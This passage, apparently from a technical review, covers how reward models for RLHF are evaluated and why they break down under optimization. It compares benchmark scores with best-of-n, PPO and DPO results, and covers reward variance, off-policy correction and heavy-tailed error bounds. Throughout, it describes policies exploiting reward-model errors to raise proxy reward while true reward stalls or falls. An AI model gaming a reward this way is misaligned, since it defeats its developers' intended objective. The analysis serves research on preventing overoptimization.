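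Variety in the mistakes mattered more. When all the incorrect solutions came from a single model, r² was between 0.50 and 0.75 depending on the model, compared with 0.82 for a random mix of models. Three versions of one wrong solution mostly repeat the same mistake, while three models tend to make different ones. All 16 designs measure average error, so this kind of measure can be nearly useless or highly informative depending on which answers it averages over.

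Some of the values could be high because the benchmarks and γ share the same 500 problems. But the strictest design, in the last row, also did well on Gaokao-math, a separate set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams. With MetaMATH-Mistral as the policy, Kim and colleagues' published scores give an r² of 0.93 between this design and best-of-64 accuracy on those problems, compared with 0.05 for RewardBench's pairs.

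### Why the closest match to γ did not best predict PPO

PPO is a harder test, because γ comes from best-of-n. Kim and colleagues trained MetaMATH-Mistral by PPO against ten of the reward models, and Llama-3 against nine. They compared the trained models' accuracy on MATH500 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

The strictest design had the highest r² with γ, at 0.94, but its r² with the PPO results for MetaMATH-Mistral was only 0.74. Averaging the nine pairs from the same solutions lowered the r² with γ to 0.89 and raised the r² with PPO to 0.83. Kim and colleagues attributed this to how best-of-n and PPO use the scores. Best-of-n keeps only the top answer, so one overrated wrong answer can spoil the result, and the strict rule penalizes that error. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples, so a partly correct ranking is still useful. The researchers also saw an instance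 of Goodhart's law, since a benchmark built to match γ as closely as possible may stop predicting the training results that γ was supposed to represent.

Their published figures suggest a simpler reason. Across the ten PPO runs, γ itself has an r² of 0.75 with the results. A benchmark that reproduced γ perfectly would therefore have an r² of 0.75, and the strictest design almost reached that limit.

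The evidence for preferring one scoring rule over the other is weak. The ten PPO policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems, a difference of only 21 problems. Best-of-64 results with the same policy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. In the nine runs with Llama-3, the gap between the two scoring rules is small, with an r² of 0.78 for the strict rule and 0.82 for the average. Both rules do far better than RewardBench's pairs, whose r² with the ten PPO results is below 0.01.

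Kim and colleagues then applied the design with three correct and three incorrect answers to programming and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. It predicted programming results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, where GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy had refused or complied, its linear relation to the results was not significant, but the rank correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

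### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the judgments of ordinary users as the true reward. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts, with 32 answers to each. The prompts come from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following instructions.

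To learn which scores on this benchmark matter, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine popular reward models in turn. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons between answers. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model ranked highest became the preferred answer, and an answer from a random position in its ranking became the rejected one. DPO then raised the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones.

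The nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes, which gave each model about 2,030 comparisons. Frick and colleagues turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model.

The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. At those ratings, the best policy would win about 56% of its comparisons with the worst. Four of the nine policies finished below the starting model's rating of 1178, though by less than the margin of error. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4 with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

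Frick and colleagues presented most of their correlations as charts. The table below gives Pearson (linear) correlations between the policies' ratings and the benchmark scores they published. The area-under-the-curve and best-of-n scores come from the online summary by Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with users' ratings of the policy |
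|---|---|
| **Human votes** | |
| Accuracy on single comparisons | 0.71 |
| Share of chatbot pairs it separates with confidence | 0.40 |
| Match with the chatbots' win rates against one another | 0.33 |
| Agreement with users where it is confident | 0.12 |
| Brier score, a measure of calibration (sign reversed) | 0.06 |
| Match with users' ranking of 20 chatbots (Kendall) | 0.06 |
| The same match (Spearman) | −0.05 |
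| **Checkable answers, average of five tests** | |
| Accuracy on pairs of a right and a wrong answer | 0.66 |
| Area under the curve, for telling right answers from wrong | 0.63 |
| Highest score reached by best-of-n, up to n = 32 | 0.59 |
| **Mathematics test alone** | |
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.75 |

Accuracy on single comparisons was a much better predictor than the measures based on ranking whole chatbots. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ordered the 20 chatbots almost exactly as users did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, the highest of the nine reward models. But it agreed with users on only 56.6% of single comparisons, the lowest figure, and the policy trained with it finished joint seventh. Frick and colleagues suggested that accuracy works better because it measures individual preferences. Ranking chatbots averages over many comparisons, which can hide errors on individual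 answers, but DPO trains on individual pairs of answers.

Nine policies are too few to separate the better measures. A correlation of 0.71 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.93, so the differences between 0.66, 0.71 and 0.75 mean very little.

Users' votes are also biased. A trivial baseline that favors longer answers agreed with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved. It was right in only 6.1% of the cases where users preferred the shorter answer. In this study, a reward model that shares users' preference for longer answers gets credit for it twice, once in its benchmark score and again in users' ratings of the policy. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations for the human-vote half of the benchmark fell slightly and those for the checkable half stayed the same.

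RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The researchers had picked the nine reward models from RewardBench's high scorers, so their scores covered only a narrow range. The result is a reason to ignore small differences at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, but it doesn't show that low scorers would have done as well.

The optimization was also mild. Selecting the best of 16 answers moves the distribution by about 1.8 nats, and DPO trained only on answers that the starting model had already written. A rare answer that the reward model badly overrated was therefore unlikely to appear, and even less likely to become common. Frick and colleagues warned that PPO might require different measures. In their best-of-n tests on programming problems, selecting from 32 or fewer answers was enough to overoptimize many reward models.

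### Weakest categories against averages

Frick and colleagues also compared average error with a form of worst-case error. They divided the human-vote prompts into six overlapping categories: hard, easy, instruction-following, coding, mathematics, and prompts where the two answers were similar. In each category, they rescaled the reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then summarized each reward model by its lowest category score, its highest, or a point in between.

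For nearly every measure, a reward model's lower category scores predicted users' ratings better than its higher ones. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80, near the bottom of the range. Frick and colleagues concluded that a policy in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain. A reward model's lowest category score measures its error on its worst group of prompts, which is similar to the distributionally robust error but simpler.

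The same calculation on their published accuracies for the nine reward models gives a correlation of 0.76 for the weakest category, 0.79 for the second weakest, 0.71 for the average of all six and 0.61 for the strongest. The order fits their conclusion, but the advantage over the average is small compared with the uncertainty from having only nine policies. Accuracy on coding prompts alone also has a correlation of 0.79, so the weakest-category score did no better than one well-chosen category, although nobody would have known in advance to choose coding.

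The five tests with checkable answers give the opposite result. With the same rescaling, the ratings correlate at only 0.30 with accuracy on each reward model's weakest test, but at 0.55 with average accuracy over the five tests. InternLM2-7B is the clearest counterexample. It ranked only 44% of the programming pairs correctly, the lowest of the nine and worse than chance, but its policy received the third-highest rating.

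The difference may arise because the human-vote categories come from the same website as most of the training prompts and all of the final votes, so a weakness in those categories affects both the training and the ratings. Weakness on a standard programming test may matter little if few users ask for anything similar. If this explanation is right, a worst-group score, like an average, would predict harm only when the groups match the prompts the policy will receive. The evidence is too limited to confirm this, since it covers only nine policies trained with one mild method.

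### Benchmark scores and training results in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* compares benchmark scores with policy results on a larger scale. In most of its sections, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from users. The benchmark is still used to test automated judges, as in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

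The benchmark's average score was a good predictor of best-of-16 results, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The models selected answers on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor, and its mathematics section was especially informative about mathematics and programming results.

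PPO results were again harder to predict. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests, against 17 reward models they had built. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but with reward models that suited the policy, the average test score leveled off at around 60 once the benchmark score passed about 50.

A different benchmark would hardly have changed the prediction. Across these 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two halves of PPE correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. Kim and colleagues found much larger differences between benchmark designs, but their reward models came from many developers and included several that score individual steps. A benchmark can mislead more easily when the reward models have different biases, such as favoring short solutions.

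The origin of the reward model had a much larger effect on PPO. Results dropped sharply when the researchers built the reward model from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both descend from the same base model. For this reason, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores improved the policy little or not at all. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the effect of the mismatched starting model. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The other benchmarks also correlated well with best-of-n results and poorly with PPO. A reward model's score on a fixed set of answers doesn't depend on which policy developers plan to train, so it can't reflect a mismatch between the reward model and the policy.

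## Measuring a reward model on the policy it trains

Two studies give different reasons why a reward model's quality depends on the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy usually writes, even if it ranks them perfectly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that the reward model that best fits the reference policy's answers generally stops being the best fit once the policy changes.

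### Reward variance and the speed of training

Reward variance is the variance of the proxy reward over a policy's own answers to a prompt:

V = E_π[(r(x, y) − E_π[r])²].

The variance V of the reward model's scores equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. It measures how far apart the reward model scores the answers the policy tends to give, whereas accuracy depends only on their order. Multiplying every score by c multiplies V by c², so comparing reward models by variance makes sense only when their scores are on a common scale.

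Razin and colleagues analyzed policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and RLOO, in the limit of very small steps and with exact gradients. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let T be the training time until the average of some reward function has risen by g. They proved that

T ≥ [min{1 − e^(−g/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))} / (8L²J²)] × V^(−1/3).

V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, and L is the length of the longest answer in tokens. J limits how strongly a change in the policy's weights can affect its outputs. Without a KL penalty, the second term in the braces is 1. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

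The proof first bounds the size of the gradient, which depends only on differences between rewards. For any threshold c, Chebyshev's inequality implies that answers whose reward is more than c from the average have total probability at most V/c². Without a KL penalty, these answers contribute at most 4LJV/c² to the gradient. The remaining answers, whose rewards are within c of the average, contribute at most 2LJc. Choosing c = V^(1/3) gives a gradient no larger than 6LJV^(1/3).

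A small initial gradient matters mainly if it stays small. Razin and colleagues proved that the variance grows no faster than a multiple of V^(4/3) per unit of time, so it needs a time proportional to V^(−1/3) to increase substantially. Until then, the weights can move only a limited distance, which limits how much the average of any reward, proxy or true, can change.

The bound is far too loose to predict training times, because it shrinks with the square of the answer length. It is also only a lower bound, so high variance allows fast training but doesn't guarantee it.

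### Why perfect accuracy can mean slow training

Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of two answers, and a reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, in the right order. The reward model gives scores near 1 and −1 only to answers that the policy almost never writes, and it ranks those correctly too. Its accuracy is 100%, but V is tiny because nearly every sampled answer scores about 0.5.

A reward model that gives one excellent answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near −1, in reverse order of quality, ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training on it still quickly raises the probability of the excellent answer, if the policy already produces that answer occasionally.

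Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given gain in true reward take arbitrarily long. Another reward model, with an accuracy of at most 2/N, where N is the number of possible answers, produces the gain in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the excellent answer. The theorem does not imply that the inaccurate reward model gives a better policy in the end. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

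The best reward model also differs between policies. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers, but one reward model scores only A highly and another scores only B highly. A policy that often answers A and almost never B improves quickly with the first reward model and very slowly with the second. The reverse holds for a policy that often answers B. Razin and colleagues proved that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large even when both policies start with the same average true reward, so no single ranking of reward models can suit both. This may partly explain why PPO results in *RewardBench 2* depended so much on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model.

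### Experiments with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward, and used it to relabel UltraFeedback. Their starting policy was a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and the original UltraFeedback answers, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs (passes over the prompts), with three runs per reward model.

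| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

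Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted that gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The compressed reward model raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones.

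The negative correlations for accuracy are due in large part to that one artificial reward model. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so we can't tell from those runs which of the two mattered. The runs do suggest that accuracy on the policy's answers is informative, although Wen and colleagues found that testing on such answers did not reliably improve predictions.

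The researchers also trained the policy directly on the true reward. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This fits the theory, since the true reward had a lower variance than any of the five trained proxies. With longer training, however, true reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and could fall, so which reward model looks best depends on when training stops. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

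In another experiment, the team trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3 billion parameters against four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The reward model that gave the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but this did not lead to higher true reward. It was also the least accurate of the four on RewardBench (65.4, against 90.9 for the best).

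### Speed without direction

Computing reward variance requires no information about the true reward, so a developer can't tell from variance alone whether training will help or harm. In the worked example with the good, neutral and exploit answers, the variance V is 0.098 under the reference policy. Scoring the exploit correctly, at −1 instead of 3, would lower V only to 0.091. At β = 0.5, where true reward has fallen well below its peak, V has risen to 1.23 because the exploit makes up a fifth of the answers.

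For the exponential tilt, the average proxy reward increases with 1/β at a rate exactly equal to its variance V under the current policy. The average true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the same policy, which can be negative.

Razin and colleagues' bound covers any bounded reward function, including the negative of the true reward, so low variance in the reward model's scores delays a fall in true reward as well as a rise. Raising the variance of a flawed reward model may simply bring overoptimization sooner. Multiplying all the scores by a constant to raise their variance does not reliably speed up training, because it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, this scaling did not change the pattern of results.

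### Why unlimited data is not enough

Ackermann and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, traced overoptimization to distribution shift, the growing difference between the policy's answers and those the reward model was trained on. More data from the reference policy reduces random error but doesn't remove this shift.

Suppose the quality of a summary rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but a reward model can only fit a straight line relating length to quality. If the reference policy writes summaries of around 100 words, the best-fitting line slopes upward however many comparisons the developers collect. Training then lengthens the summaries. Once they are around 300 words long, the best-fitting line slopes downward, but the reward model still scores longer summaries higher.

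The fitted reward model is a statistically inconsistent estimate of the best one for the current policy. Even with unlimited data, the two generally match only before the first update. This argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. If it could, unlimited data from a policy that gives every answer some probability would identify the true reward for all policies. Human preferences are probably too complicated for a reward model to capture fully, but a more flexible model may be less affected by the shift.

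Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by reweighting the old comparisons. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x)] / [π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x)].

Multiplying each comparison's loss by w makes its expected value equal to the expected loss on pairs drawn from the current policy π. The annotator's choice probability cancels out because it depends on the answers, not on the policy that generated them. The calculation needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the old answers, so no new answers or labels are necessary.

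The weights make the estimate much noisier. Ackermann and colleagues proved an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight, W, and includes a term that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. If W is 100, keeping that term as small as it would be without weights takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

In the worked example at β = 0.5, the exploit is about 200 times as likely as at the start, and a comparison between a good answer and an exploit has a weight of about 715. Only about 20 of every 100,000 original comparisons are of this kind, but they carry 14% of the total weight. The effective sample size of 100,000 comparisons is therefore about 60 by the usual formula, which divides N by the average squared weight. Reweighting also can't correct the score of an exploit that never appeared in the original data.

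### What the correction gained over PPO

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the full weights on an artificial problem where each output was a point on a plane and the reward model was a very small neural network. With ordinary PPO, true reward rose and then fell. When they reweighted the reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

For language models, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples, because retraining after each policy update would take too much compute. They also computed each round's KL penalty against the latest policy instead of the original reference policy. The table compares the share of answers that a gold reward model scored higher than the dataset's reference answers.

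| Task | Starting model | PPO | Three rounds with corrected reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarization | Pythia 6.9B (GRPO, an alternative to PPO) | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The Pythia 1B summarization figures are averages over three runs, while the others come from single runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, since PPO did much worse than DPO (64.8%) with that model. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

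The weights may not have produced these gains. To control the noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which would turn a weight of 715 into 1.007. They also limited large weights by comparing the current policy with a mixture of the two policies. The reweighted loss was therefore almost the same as the ordinary one.

A separate set of single runs with Pythia 1B suggests another explanation. PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the KL penalty's reference policy raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain required no change to the reward model. Retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would show how much of the rest depends on the weights.

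Retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than retraining every 100,000, which Ackermann and colleagues attributed to restarting PPO's estimate of expected reward in each round. The method also requires the original policy's probability for every answer in the preference data. Public datasets that mix answers from many chatbots usually don't include those probabilities.

### New labels during training

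Developers can instead collect new comparisons from the current policy. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human annotators. The standard method collected all comparisons from the starting policy before training. The online method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons of the policy's latest answers. A third method did the same but selected the pairs of answers on which an ensemble of 100 small reward networks disagreed most.

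With this selection, fewer than 20,000 labels produced a policy as good as the one the standard method produced with 200,000. Unlike reweighting, new labels can cover answers missing from the original data, but someone has to provide them throughout training. As in other gold-model experiments, the experiment could not detect whether the policy exploited the simulated annotator's own mistakes.

Up-to-date labels alone did not make training stable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. These methods' policy updates favored an answer according to p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer in its pair. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. The constant changes the policy update but not the reward model, so outdated reward scores were probably not the main cause.

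Other methods update the reward model without new labels from people or a separate judge. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, in which the reward model also receives the policy's internal activations. At each step, the reward model trains on a pair of answers to the same prompt, with the answer it scored highest labeled as preferred and the one it scored lowest labeled as rejected. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores, which also tends to raise reward variance. R2M updates only a small part of the reward model, so it adds little computation.

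On summarization, R2M raised RLOO's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. A similar update to the reward model's output layer, but without the policy's activations, lowered the win rate to 66.9%, so training on self-generated labels can do harm. With a Llama 3 policy, the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, used a related method that labels an answer good if it scores above the expected score for its prompt and bad if it scores below. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. But both methods would label an exploit that the reward model overrates as a good answer, and could push its score higher.

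## Rare, very large errors and worst-case bounds

A developer who can't predict which answers a policy will drift toward could try to limit the reward model's error on every possible answer. Such a limit gives the simplest guarantee against overoptimization, which holds for any policy and training method.

### The 2ε bound

Suppose that the proxy reward r never differs from the true reward t by more than ε. Among the policies that a developer allows, such as all those within a KL budget, let π have the highest average proxy reward and π\* the highest average true reward. The regret splits into three parts:

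E_π\*[t] − E_π[t] = (E_π\*[t] − E_π\*[r]) + (E_π\*[r] − E_π[r]) + (E_π[r] − E_π[t]).

The first and third parts are at most ε each. The second is never positive, because no allowed policy has a higher proxy reward than π. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. No smaller bound holds in general. If two answers have true rewards of 2ε and 0 and the reward model scores both at ε, a policy that always gives the worse answer is optimal for the proxy and has a regret of 2ε.

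For language models, ε is hard to determine. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, put the number of possible token sequences at more than 10^2000, so no search can cover them all. An error found by searching shows only that ε is at least that large. The regret bound, 2ε, is also uninformative once it exceeds the range of the true reward. In the earlier example with good, neutral and exploit answers, it allows a regret of 8, although true rewards differ by at most 2.

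The derivation uses much less than a limit on every error. Dropping the second part leaves

regret ≤ E_π[e] − E_π\*[e],

where e = r − t. Only two kinds of error count, overrating what the trained policy writes and underrating what the best policy would write. An enormous error on an answer that neither policy gives does no harm.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who train agents to act over many steps, such as moving through a maze, have looked for an error measure that guarantees low regret. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC first removes differences between two reward functions that cannot affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for approaching a place paired with an equal penalty for leaving it. It then computes the correlation ρ between the reward functions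 over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most

16 K ‖t‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖t‖₂ is the size of the true reward and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. K limits how much more often the two optimal policies take any step than the coverage distribution does. It plays the same part as the coverage coefficient C in the bound on average error, but depends on the largest ratio instead of an average one. If optimization makes some step a million times as common, K is at least a million.

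The researchers built a reward function called Mirage to expose this weakness. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. They measured Mirage's distance from the true reward using steps from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two, then trained new policies on Mirage.

| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
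|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert steps, Mirage looked better than any learned reward function in the table, but it produced the worst policy. Only the mixture included enough steps behind the wall to reveal the error. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a very broad coverage distribution makes EPIC evaluate a learned reward far from its training data, where its values are inaccurate, and that some of those steps may be physically impossible.

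*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances between reward functions that account for the environment's dynamics. In the version scaled from 0 to 1, a distance near 0 means that two reward functions rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means almost the opposite order. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a distance d and positive constants U and L, switching to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly loses at most U × d times the range of achievable true return. They also proved that some such switch loses at least L × d times that range. EPIC has no equivalent guarantee, because ‖t‖₂ can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

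The constants U and L depend on the environment, and U can be huge. For example, suppose a policy makes a single choice among N answers, half of them good and half bad, and the reward model's only error is to score one bad answer as good. A STARC distance based on Euclidean length is then about 1/√N, but a policy that always gives that answer can lose the entire range of true reward. So U must be at least about √N, which is 10^1000 for 10^2000 possible texts. A distance based on the largest single difference avoids this problem, but it is essentially the worst-case error.

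Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. Regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with the comparable STARC distance. The pairs were random, so these figures provide little evidence about a reward function that is right nearly everywhere and badly wrong in one place.

Both distances also require the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest measuring the distances among several learned reward functions and trusting the largest cluster. But reward models that learned the same mistake from the same data would also form a cluster, so the largest cluster could be wrong.

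### Heavy-tailed error

A KL penalty is supposed to make the worst case matter less by keeping the policy close to the reference. Kwa and colleagues asked when it succeeds. Their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error e is heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) P(e > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0,

so that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Strictly, a model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs and so a largest error, but a heavy-tailed distribution may still describe its errors well over the range that matters.

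Heavy-tailed errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues then construct a policy as follows. Pick a high threshold u and a constant c. Scale up the probabilities of all answers with a proxy reward above u, by one common factor, until they total c/u, and scale the rest down. These answers now add at least u × c/u = c to the average proxy reward. With F(u) for their original total probability, the KL divergence is at most about

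(c/u) log(1/F(u)).

For a heavy-tailed reward and any positive a, log(1/F(u)) is smaller than a × u once u is large enough. The KL divergence is then below a × c. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence approaches zero as u grows, while the gain in proxy reward stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

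The table applies this construction with c = 10 to a power law, F(u) = u⁻³, and to an exponential, F(u) = e⁻ᵘ. The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row for the power law and by about 10 for the exponential.

| Threshold u | New share of answers above u | KL, power law (nats) | KL, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |
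| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's as the KL goes to zero. In what they call catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward doesn't improve on the reference policy's. The regret is then the whole benefit that training could have brought. The true reward need not fall below its starting point, and at a very small KL it can't fall far if very bad answers are also exponentially rare.

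Such policies exist by the theorem, but training may not find them. However, when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and β is fixed, there is no optimal policy for training to find instead, because the normalizing sum of the exponential tilt is infinite.

### Light-tailed, independent error

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero.

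This follows from the exponential tilt, whose factor exp(r/β) equals exp(t/β) times exp(e/β). When t and e are independent, the second factor changes only the distribution of errors. The true reward then has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized it directly with the same β, and the error only adds to the KL. If the true reward and the error are both normal with the same variance, the error doubles the KL. The argument requires exp(e/β) to have a finite average, which is true for every β when errors are normal but not for any β when they are heavy-tailed.

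Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n, and the results agreed with the theory. They gave the true reward a standard deviation of 2 and the error one of 1, and raised n to 65,536. With normal errors, true reward kept rising. With lognormal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, it rose and then declined, and in five of six cases the decline began at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, it never rose noticeably. By the formula that Wen and colleagues used, normal errors of this size imply an accuracy of about 85%. Lognormal or t-distributed errors with the same variance would give a slightly higher accuracy, because most of them are smaller, so selecting for accuracy would favor the reward models whose true reward eventually declines.

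Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created the same contrast with a trained reward model. They raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This makes the tails much heavier but doesn't change the ranking of any two answers, so accuracy stays the same. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model to supply the gold reward. With the transformed scores, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Part of the collapse may have occurred because the transformation enlarged the highest scores while the penalty coefficient β stayed at 1, which made the penalty weaker relative to the reward.

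Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, made gold reward level off instead. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C. For the power-law policies in the table above, this divergence rises from 9.2 to 18.4 nats as the KL falls toward zero, so limiting it rules out those policies. Zhang and colleagues proved that a Rényi limit caps the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Their theorem doesn't show how much of the remaining gain is real.

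### Testing two reward models for heavy tails

To see whether this applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two public ones, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They could observe the models' scores but not their errors, and reasoned that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, which left the result ambiguous. They then had Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy, write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores on these were approximately normal.

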